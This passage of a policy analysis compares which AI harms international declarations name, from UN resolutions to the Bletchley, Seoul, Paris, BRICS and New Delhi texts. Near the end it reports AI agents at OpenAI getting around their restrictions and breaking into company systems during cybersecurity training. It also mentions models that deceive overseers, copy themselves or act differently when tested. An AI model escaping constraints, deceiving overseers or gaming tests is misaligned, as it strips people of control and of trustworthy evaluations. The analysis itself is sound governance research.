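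In one contribution, Urvashi Aneja, founder of a research studio in Goa, India, called the lack of "oversight capacity" one of the least-discussed AI divides. A country may have access to AI but be unable to check whether a system it has bought is safe. Declarations usually treat safety and access as separate subjects, though they are the same problem for that country.

Resolution 79/325 requires the Dialogue's co-chairs to summarize each meeting, and the Dialogue was never meant to produce a declaration. The outcome text is therefore the co-chairs' account of the discussion, not wording that 193 governments have accepted. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the format as "non-negotiating". Speakers can mention any civilian harm, but no government has to accept that the harm exists.

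A form of negotiation is due to begin at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and try to reach agreement on the "common understandings" that remain from the abandoned declaration.

### American refusal and Chinese support

In 2024, the Biden administration considered new UN bodies unnecessary, but it led a UN resolution on AI and supported one led by China. By 2025, the Trump administration opposed global governance of AI itself.

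The United States did not insist on a vote on resolution 79/325 in August 2025, though. A month later, according to CSIS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. It was the only country to push back, and it stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue the next day.

Kratsios also dismissed some of the risks, calling existential risk an "ideological fixation" along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". Eighteen months earlier, the American representative had used the word "existential" when introducing resolution 78/265. The United States had become sceptical of parts of its own earlier case for action, as well as of the UN's role.

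When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the American representative, Lovelace, objected to the "nontransparent way" in which its members were chosen. Lovelace also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The UN could answer the first objection by publishing more about the selection, but no procedural reform would resolve the second, because authoritarian states are members of the UN.

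China warned that AI governance could become a game for a club of wealthy nations, and presented itself as the defender of countries outside that club. At the Security Council debate, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS read as a reference to American export controls. CSIS argued that China supports UN governance partly because rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. That may be true, but China's complaint about wealthy clubs is fair, given the membership of the G7 and the OECD.

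China has also put effort into technical standards, which attract less attention than resolutions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from Geneva that a Chinese state-backed academy was leading work at the ITU on an international system for testing AI models. Diplomats can name a harm in a resolution without saying how to measure it, but the people who write a test have to choose what to measure. Developers may give the test more attention than the resolution.

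### Does universal membership weaken the language on risk?

One argument is that a list of risks shrinks when all UN members negotiate it, because so many states have to agree. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. CSIS described resolution 79/325 as a "minimum common denominator". The disappearance of early warnings and unknown risks from the Compact fits this view, as does the tightening of the military exclusion.

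The United States had accepted language on cyberattacks, dangerous biology and problems of control in both the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima Code. Less than five months later, in March 2024, none of it was in the UN resolution that American diplomats had drafted. They may have given it up in negotiations, or left it out from the start because they wanted a text about development. In either case, the wider audience probably influenced what the text left out.

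Texts negotiated by all UN members can name as many harms as texts negotiated by smaller groups, or more. In the comparison of declarations, resolution 78/265 names one more harm than the Bletchley Declaration, and the Compact names as many as the Hiroshima Code. Only resolution 78/311, which is narrower, names far fewer. Universal membership does seem to change which harms are named and how severe they sound. The word "catastrophic" appears in the Bletchley Declaration but in neither of the two resolutions.

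Some harms are also much easier to see from outside the groups of wealthy countries. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, cite an ITU estimate that more than 150 countries have no AI computing centres. They argue that rules written by small groups of countries will reflect the interests of the few who control the technology.

Both 2024 resolutions, for example, call for AI that preserves linguistic diversity, but neither explains what goes wrong without it. The scientific panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in a message to a patient, "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such a mistake could kill someone, even without a malicious user or an especially advanced system. Language is not among the seven risks that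 the Hiroshima Code lists for testing, so a developer could test for all seven in English and never find the problem.

A sceptic could reply that unequal access is an easy harm to name. Microsoft and Meta both took part in the launch of the Dialogue, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recommended private investment in infrastructure to close the gap between countries. CSIS pointed out that such work brings the companies business as well as a better reputation. A government that names unequal access is asking for more AI, which few AI companies will resist, whereas naming loss of control might lead to less. The harms added when all UN members negotiate may therefore be real but also the easiest for powerful companies and states to acknowledge.

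On balance, the inclusion argument is stronger for access, language and jobs, where the additions are visible in the texts. The dilution argument is strongest for military AI, where successive drafts show the limit getting tighter. The evidence is weaker for loss of control and biological weapons, because no available UN draft shows negotiators removing wording on either. The 2027 consultations should provide better evidence, because this time governments will start with a scientific report that names loss of control. Their "common understandings" will show whether they kept it.

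## How does the list change with a summit's host and signatories?

The AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi come close to a natural experiment, because the host and signatories changed while the format stayed roughly the same. Each time, the host government led the drafting, and other governments decided whether to endorse a non-binding text.

The harms named in the declarations also changed a great deal. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers named biological weapons and AI systems that deceive the people supervising them. In New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk".

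The table below also includes a statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The statement was not part of the summit series, but it shows which risks one coalition listed without the United States or the EU.

| Text | Host's theme | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
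| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": AI in the public interest | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes |
| BRICS, July 2025 | Fair access and a central role for the UN | BRICS members | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "People, Planet, Progress" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

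The next table codes the same texts in the way used earlier for the six main declarations.

| Harm | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | BRICS | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Disinformation | Named | Absent | Named | Named | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Named | Mentioned | Absent | Named | Mentioned |
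| Biological and other weapons of mass harm | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent (excluded) | Absent (excluded) | Absent |
| Jobs | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Named | Mentioned |
| Environment | Mentioned | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Unequal access between countries | Mentioned | Mentioned | Named | Named | Mentioned |
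| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Absent |

In the environment row, the Paris cell reads "named" because the signatories referred to the "energy impact" of AI, which can only be harmful. Jobs are only "mentioned" because the signatories referred to "impacts" on the job market, which could be good or bad. The New Delhi environment cell also reads "named", but only because of one clause about AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. A stricter coder would write "mentioned" there, and the New Delhi declaration would then name no harm.

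### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, which South Korea hosted with the United Kingdom as co-chair, produced two main texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which refers to a "broad range of risks" but names hardly any. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

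The ministers described two severe risks. An AI model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might have the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

"Propensity" means that a system might tend to do these things. The Bletchley negotiators had replaced a draft passage on AI systems that seek influence with the milder "issues of control". Seven months later in Seoul, many of the same governments accepted something close to the original idea. Brazil and China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, which is weak evidence that either had objected to the draft passage in 2023. The Seoul ministers also cited a new interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which may have persuaded previously doubtful governments.

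The Seoul text no longer named bias or disinformation. The "deception" it mentions is by an AI system trying to escape oversight. The ministers did promise to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks", almost exactly Kamala Harris's phrase from November 2023, but they did not list the other risks. They added one harm, by asking developers to consider how much energy and other resources their systems consume. They also hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

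All ten countries that signed the vague Seoul text also signed the specific one, along with 17 others. This casts some doubt on the idea that small, like-minded groups write bolder lists. The two texts had the same host and were a day apart, so the difference probably has more to do with each text's purpose. Leaders endorsed a general direction and left the details to their ministers.

### Paris, February 2025

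France, which co-chaired the summit with India, wanted a bigger and more optimistic event. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. The five topics were public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

The Paris statement was the first in the series to name the concentration of power, specifically market power. The version circulated three days before the summit, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six priorities. One is to create good conditions for AI innovation while "avoiding market concentration". The statement describes work on public interest AI, energy and jobs, but proposes nothing to prevent market concentration.

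The Paris statement dropped weapons, evasion of oversight and misuse, along with the thresholds pledged in Seoul. In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity".

These cuts came before the final week. Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft dated 30 January, which has the same wording on risks as the 7 February version. The most notable change between the two is a new footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", though the Bletchley Declaration has no such limit.

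In a November note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024), France had already told EU ministers which risks it considered legitimate concerns: misinformation, discriminatory bias, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, a lack of transparency and a wider digital divide. The note did not list biological weapons or loss of control, but it did propose discussions on preserving competition in AI. France's priorities therefore seem to explain both the most important omission and the most important addition. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

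Negotiation probably weakened other parts of the text. EU member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the final version took account of their feedback, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). On 4 February Hersey (2025) reported that the latest drafts had again scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Bias and malicious use, both in the French note, were missing from the 30 January draft, but it is unclear who removed them.

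The Paris summit disappointed critics who cared about quite different harms. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the leaked draft did nothing about the risks of superintelligent AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* observed that current harms also got little attention at the summit.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British government spokesperson on why Britain did not sign. The spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

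Britain cited a missing risk as a reason not to sign the declaration, which governments rarely do. However, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States did not set out its reasons, so the evidence for them is second-hand. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* also lists the environment among the American objections, along with a role for the UN and references to existential risk. Neither the draft of 30 January nor the version of 7 February refers to existential risk, so the Americans may have been objecting to an earlier draft,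 or the account may be mistaken.

Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris fits either account. He said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (quoted in GZERO Media, 2025), then turned to AI opportunity and the dangers of excessive regulation.

### The BRICS list, July 2025

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro five months after the Paris summit and agreed on a separate statement on AI governance. It names eight of the eleven harms, more than any other declaration compared here.

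BRICS named some risks that are not in the table. Its leaders were concerned that people who rely too much on AI may think and decide less well for themselves. They also named the misappropriation of cultural heritage by AI developers, and technical standards that keep small companies and poorer countries out of the market.

The passage on concentration of power is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The leaders wrote that AGI could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence "if concentrated in the hands of a few actors". These actors could be companies or countries, so the passage covers market power and national advantage, but it does not cover political control. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closer to that in a speech reported in D'Auria's *Artificial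 intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, when he warned against AI becoming a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires".

The BRICS leaders' description of disinformation reflects their group's membership. The G7 had listed disinformation among threats to democratic values. The BRICS leaders feared that it would manipulate public opinion, incite "social unrest" and undermine trust in public institutions, which can worry a government whether or not it holds free elections. They did not list state surveillance or weapons of mass harm. They excluded military AI and mentioned control only as a need for human authority and oversight.

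### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. In January, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) described India's approach as focused on inclusion.

The declaration consists mostly of plans to spread AI more widely. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from nine days before the summit's main meeting of governments. The draft has the same sentences on safety, trust and access as the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. The editors changed nothing of substance after 10 February. They corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity", fixed some grammar and punctuation, and filled in the list of countries.

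The differences from earlier summits are much larger.

| Subject | New Delhi, draft and adopted text alike | Earlier summit text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The word does not appear | Paris: "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Safety | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Paris: "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Security | "potential security aspects" that need more study | Seoul: capabilities "that could pose severe risks" |
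| Trust | "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" | Seoul: "the particular responsibility of developers" |
| Access | "the affordability of and access to AI resources" | Paris: the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" |

The word "safe" is missing, though the UN, the G7 and the Paris signatories had all used it. The row on security has "aspects" where one would expect "risks".

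The Council labelled the February draft "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. The European Commission had announced in mid-January that it intended to enter into discussions, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). Governments could have removed a risk in the almost four weeks between that announcement and the February draft, but no draft from that period has been found.

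Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* lists "inclusion" as the subject of one of the seven working groups. But the matching part of the declaration is headed "Access for Social Empowerment", and the words "inclusion" and "inclusive" appear nowhere in the text.

India had also signed the BRICS statement, which calls "robust infrastructure, meaningful connectivity, and digital inclusion" prerequisites for deploying AI. The New Delhi declaration lists the prerequisites as "robust digital infrastructure and meaningful and affordable connectivity", without digital inclusion. The drafters may have adapted the BRICS sentence and dropped inclusion, or both sentences may come from an older text, since much of the declaration's language derives from UN resolutions, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

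India wanted as many signatures as possible. The declaration was due on a Friday but had not appeared by Saturday afternoon. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reports that the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped to pass 80. The final list includes Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and Cuba.

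### How three governments could sign the same text

The text leaves out nearly everything the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention the UN, diversity or climate, and it does not use "inclusive" or "sustainable", the two adjectives in the Paris statement's title. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. In six places the signatories "take note" of an initiative, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting formal global governance.

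The declaration's main subject, wider access to AI, also suited American policy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the US delegation, offered other countries American chips, models and finance. A government that wants to export AI can easily sign a promise to widen access to it. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI and criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The closest thing to a harm in the declaration is AI's demand for energy and natural resources, which appears under the heading of efficiency and could be read as a supply problem.

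Kratsios named two forms of concentrated power in his speech, but blamed both on efforts to make AI safe. He said that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and that centralised management in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" more likely.

TIME described China as all but absent from the summit. IAPS noted that the Chinese delegation was smaller than in Paris and that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. The declaration refers twice to respect for national sovereignty or national laws and recommends open-source AI "where appropriate". Both fit positions China had already taken, and the declaration does not criticise China.

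Britain's signature is harder to explain, because by the standard it had set in Paris it should have refused again. The New Delhi text is vaguer about global governance than the Paris statement, and its passage on security covers the security of AI systems in general and does not mention national security.

The British may not have wanted to sign in Paris without the Americans. That would explain both decisions, but there is no direct evidence for it. Before that summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had suggested in Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the United States did.

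### Do coalitions decide which harms are named?

Similar groups of states have produced different lists, which suggests that the states at the table don't decide the list. Of the 27 countries whose ministers named biological weapons and deceptive AI in Seoul, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and the EU signed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, yet no harm is named in both texts.

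The number of signatories alone does not explain the result. The New Delhi text was endorsed by 90 countries, compared with 25 that signed in Seoul, and each additional country could have made agreement harder. But the UN General Assembly has more than twice as many members as the New Delhi text has endorsers, and its resolution 78/265 named bias, disinformation, privacy and several other harms.

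The host's priorities explain more of the change in the list than the signatories do. Britain chose misuse and loss of control for Bletchley, France cared about competition and energy, and India cared about access. Each host had made its interests known weeks or months before the final text. The two explanations overlap, because hosts also influence who signs by sending the invitations and deciding how hard to pursue signatures.

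India's record is a problem for this account, however. In Paris its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "governance and standards" to manage risks, The Wire reported, and in July India joined the BRICS statement, which lists eight harms. India was therefore willing to name risks, and its omission of them seven months later makes more sense if it was drafting for a group that included the Trump administration.

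A change of government may affect which statements a country signs. The United States signed the Seoul statement, with its passages on inclusivity and the environmental footprint of AI, under President Biden. It refused to sign the Paris statement less than a month after President Trump took office. A list of signatory states does not show this change of administration, which can matter more than the country's name. Britain also changed government between Seoul and Paris, but the effect there is less clear, because the new government asked for more attention to security, a concern the old one had shared. The Trump administration cannot have caused all the omissions in Paris, because the French had left weapons and loss of control out of their plans two months before it took office.

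The fourth explanation, that the lists simply followed events in AI, does not fit loss of control, because governments wrote less about it as the evidence and warnings grew. CSIS judged that the capabilities and risks of frontier models had increased enormously between Bletchley and Paris, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out a week before the Paris summit. In New Delhi, IAPS reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Events may still have shaped the lists by raising the commercial stakes. Brookings attributes the new focus on spreading AI partly to countries' fear of being left out, and they have more reason for that fear the faster AI improves.

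The most plausible explanation is that hosts choose the subjects, while the governments whose signatures they most want can get particular words removed. This fits the New Delhi summit well but the Paris summit only in part, since the French kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the declaration's title and lost the American signature.

Four summits are too few to show whether the host or the signatories have more influence on the list. The host changed every time, the list of signatories grew from Seoul onwards, and the American administration changed halfway through, so almost any two summits differ in several ways. The missing drafts would help more than another comparison of final texts, especially the New Delhi draft from January 2026 and the Paris drafts from before 30 January 2025. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, when President Trump will still be in office.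 If the Swiss put loss of control in their draft and the United States signs, the host's priorities will look more important. If the subject is in the first draft but not the last, the evidence that signatories influence the list will be much stronger.

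## Does the expected timing of a harm decide whether it is named?

Timing affects which harms governments name but does not fully determine it. Armed forces already use AI, yet none of the declarations compared so far names military use as a risk. Bias is also a present harm, and the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima Code, the OECD Principles and the three UN texts of 2024 all name it, but the summit texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi do not. Biological weapons built with AI's help are mostly a future concern, yet governments named such weapons or the misuse of biotechnology at Bletchley, in the Hiroshima Code and in Seoul. But drafters date harms in different ways, and each way makes some harms easier to include than others.

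### Three ways of dating a harm

At Bletchley, governments tied the timing of harm to advances in AI rather than to dates. They were concerned with models that match or exceed "today's most advanced" ones, and with dangers that arise whenever a model becomes able to cause them. In the text the UK government published, signatories encourage developers to plan for harmful capabilities and effects "that may emerge". This wording suits weapons and loss of control, which depend on what the newest models can do. It is a poor fit for bias in an old credit-scoring program, because that harm emerged years ago from a system that isn't advanced.

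In 2015, UN member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on poverty, health, climate and other subjects, with a 2030 deadline. The United Nations describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place to examine, among other things, how cooperation can "accelerate progress" on these goals. With that deadline, slow progress is itself a harm, and a country without computing power or trained staff is losing time now. This may help explain why all three UN texts of 2024 name unequal access. Jobs and the environment fit too, since there are goals on both. Loss of control has no matching goal, and a danger expected in 2035 falls after the deadline, so delegates had no ready place for such risks, though they could still have added them.

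People who write about rights and data protection usually start from something that has happened. In its chapter on human rights, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries "have had their images manipulated" into sexual deepfakes. It also recommends a method for assessing AI's effect on human rights that researchers built from more than 700 past decisions by European data protection authorities.

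Privacy regulators do consider future AI systems, but they apply existing privacy principles to them. The Global Privacy Assembly, their worldwide association, adopted its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) twelve days before the Bletchley summit. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, a co-sponsor, explained in *IPC joins international regulators in support of resolutions on artificial intelligence* that the purpose was for core privacy principles to govern "existing and emergent AI systems". The regulators took a similar approach two years later when they called for safeguards against people extracting personal data from trained models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) interprets this as traditional data protection applied to a new technology. This approach lets regulators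 address a future system if it would repeat a known kind of harm. It gives them little basis for addressing an AI model that copies itself to another computer, because that has no precedent in privacy law.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Debates about AI often sort harms into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels run together four separate questions:

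- *Capabilities*: does the harm come from today's AI, or from much more advanced systems?
- *Impacts*: will society feel the effects immediately or far in the future?
- *Certainty*: is the harm well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity*: is it important to concentrate on harms of very large scale?

Officials date harms in three ways, each a matter of degree. The Bletchley signatories asked about capabilities, UN diplomats ask when the impacts will come, and privacy regulators ask how certain the harm is. Delegates who agree that a risk is "long-term" may therefore mean that it depends on better technology, that it is decades away, or that nobody has proved it.

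Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion this causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out, Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

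The table applies the four questions to some of the harms in the declarations.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's AI | Immediate | Well documented | Serious for each applicant |
| Help with a biological weapon | Today's AI or somewhat better | Possibly soon | Poorly understood | Could be catastrophic |
| Severe loss of control | More advanced AI | Unknown | Disputed | Could be catastrophic |
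| Inequality that biased systems make permanent | Today's AI | Over decades | Uncertain | Large |

Researchers who study today's AI systems tend to look at immediate effects, while those who look decades ahead tend to study advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried most about harms like permanent inequality, because neither group tends to study them. They also thought that people were neglecting medium-term questions, such as what present trends might do to a particular industry within five to ten years.

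The four questions are not fully independent. Very large harms are often speculative, so drafters who insist on certainty tend to leave them out, and those who care most about such harms have to accept some guesswork. Critics have complained that the declarations omit extreme harms and also that they rely on speculation.

### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

Some critics complain that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from people already harmed by AI, who need it more. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics. Opponents of Bletchley's narrow scope made much the same argument that autumn. The British House of Lords later agreed in part, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural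 imposition*. The Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation, though they could not rule out catastrophe.

Some critics also suspect that technology companies like the subject of extinction because it draws attention away from what their products do now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects, on behalf of the global South, that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the situation of poorer countries well. In Kenya, misinformation was already doing damage before large language models existed.

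Displacement is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They assigned participants to four groups, three of which read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

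The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose slightly. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

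In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The larger third study found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of the mixed results.

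But a displacement effect could exist among negotiators even if ordinary readers show none. A survey respondent can rate two risks highly, but a summit has a fixed number of hours and a delegation may have only one person covering AI, so time spent on the wording about weapons is unavailable for the wording about bias. Negotiators also follow their governments' instructions, so their personal worries matter less than their governments' priorities. And reading five headlines is much less exposure than months of briefings for a summit about one kind of risk.

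Research on policy documents is more relevant but does not settle the question. *WHO and artificial intelligence* uses a distinction between "strong" narratives, in which AI is humanlike, transformative or a threat to existence, and "weak" ones about particular applications. The researchers who proposed it found a "remarkable ambivalence" between the two in policy documents, which suggests that drafters often use both.

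The declarations offer another test of whether attention to catastrophe pushes out present harms. If it does, present harms should return when catastrophes are left out. Seoul fits the argument, because ministers named biological weapons and AI that escapes oversight but dropped bias and disinformation. Paris fits in part. The signatories left out weapons and loss of control and named disinformation, energy use, unequal access and market power, but they did not restore bias or privacy. New Delhi does not fit, because its declaration contains no catastrophe and almost no present harm, so its drafters must have had another reason for leaving bias out. The Hiroshima Code is also a counterexample, because the G7 listed weapons, self-copying models, bias and privacy together.

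Displacement therefore looks like a real danger at a meeting with a narrow agenda, and a weak explanation for the omissions in general.

### The evidence dilemma

The opposite complaint is that requiring present evidence excludes severe future risks from declarations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the "evidence dilemma" because policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, acting may no longer help.

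Evidence arrives late for several reasons. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and they design many of the safety tests themselves. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The technology also changes faster than studies appear. The panel cites CyberGym, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, on which the success rate of leading models rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A government that commissioned a one-year study of AI and cyberattacks at the start of that period would have received findings about systems that few people still used.

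Secretary-General António Guterres has spoken for both sides of the dilemma. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for "less hype, less fear" and more facts, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). In July, when the panel's report came out, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The two statements are compatible if governments take precautions while scientists are still collecting facts, but a delegate arguing over a particular sentence could quote either one in support.

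The dilemma could be used to justify naming any frightening possibility, since a lack of evidence never counts against it. The panel partly answers this objection by noting that mistakes with AI are not always reversible. An employer can withdraw a biased hiring tool, even if some of the harm can't be undone, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Irreversibility is a reason to consider a risk early, but it does not show how likely the risk is.

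The objection is also a stronger argument against spending money on a harm than against naming it in a declaration. The Bletchley signatories disagreed about the risk of catastrophe but still named it, because the word "may" committed none of them to a probability. Weak evidence is a poor reason to leave a harm out of a text that has no legal force. A harm can also be left out despite strong evidence, as bias was from the New Delhi declaration.

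### When a future risk becomes a present one

Loss of control shows how the expected timing of a harm can change. In early 2025, the International AI Safety Report said that expert opinion on it varied "greatly", from implausible to likely, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. By July 2026, the UN panel could cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions.

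Between May and July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario, with limited immediate consequences.

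The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Researchers had long warned that loss of control would require a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's press release of 21 September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that these conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

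However, only part of the risk has already occurred. The panel's definition of loss of control covers a failure to direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In this incident, people failed to constrain the agents but did stop them. The panel separated its findings about the incident from possible future developments and did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It warned only that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

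Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misinterpreted the incident and that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather hold the company liable for an ordinary failure of security and oversight than base the case for action on contested claims about catastrophe.

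Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and warn that talk of "rogue" agents could help the company's defence. The list also shows that the change in timing has a practical effect, because officials can investigate a harm under existing laws once it has occurred and there is a victim.

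The panel and its critics agree on more than their language suggests. The panel's first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also discusses liability, but points to difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to pay. They disagree mainly about the next, more capable system. Better security and the threat of lawsuits should prevent another incident if poor security explains this one, but if training gives agents goals of their own, those measures may fail once agents can plan around them. Because this incident involved both weak safeguards and misbehaving agents, it cannot show which view is right.

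### Harms that build up slowly

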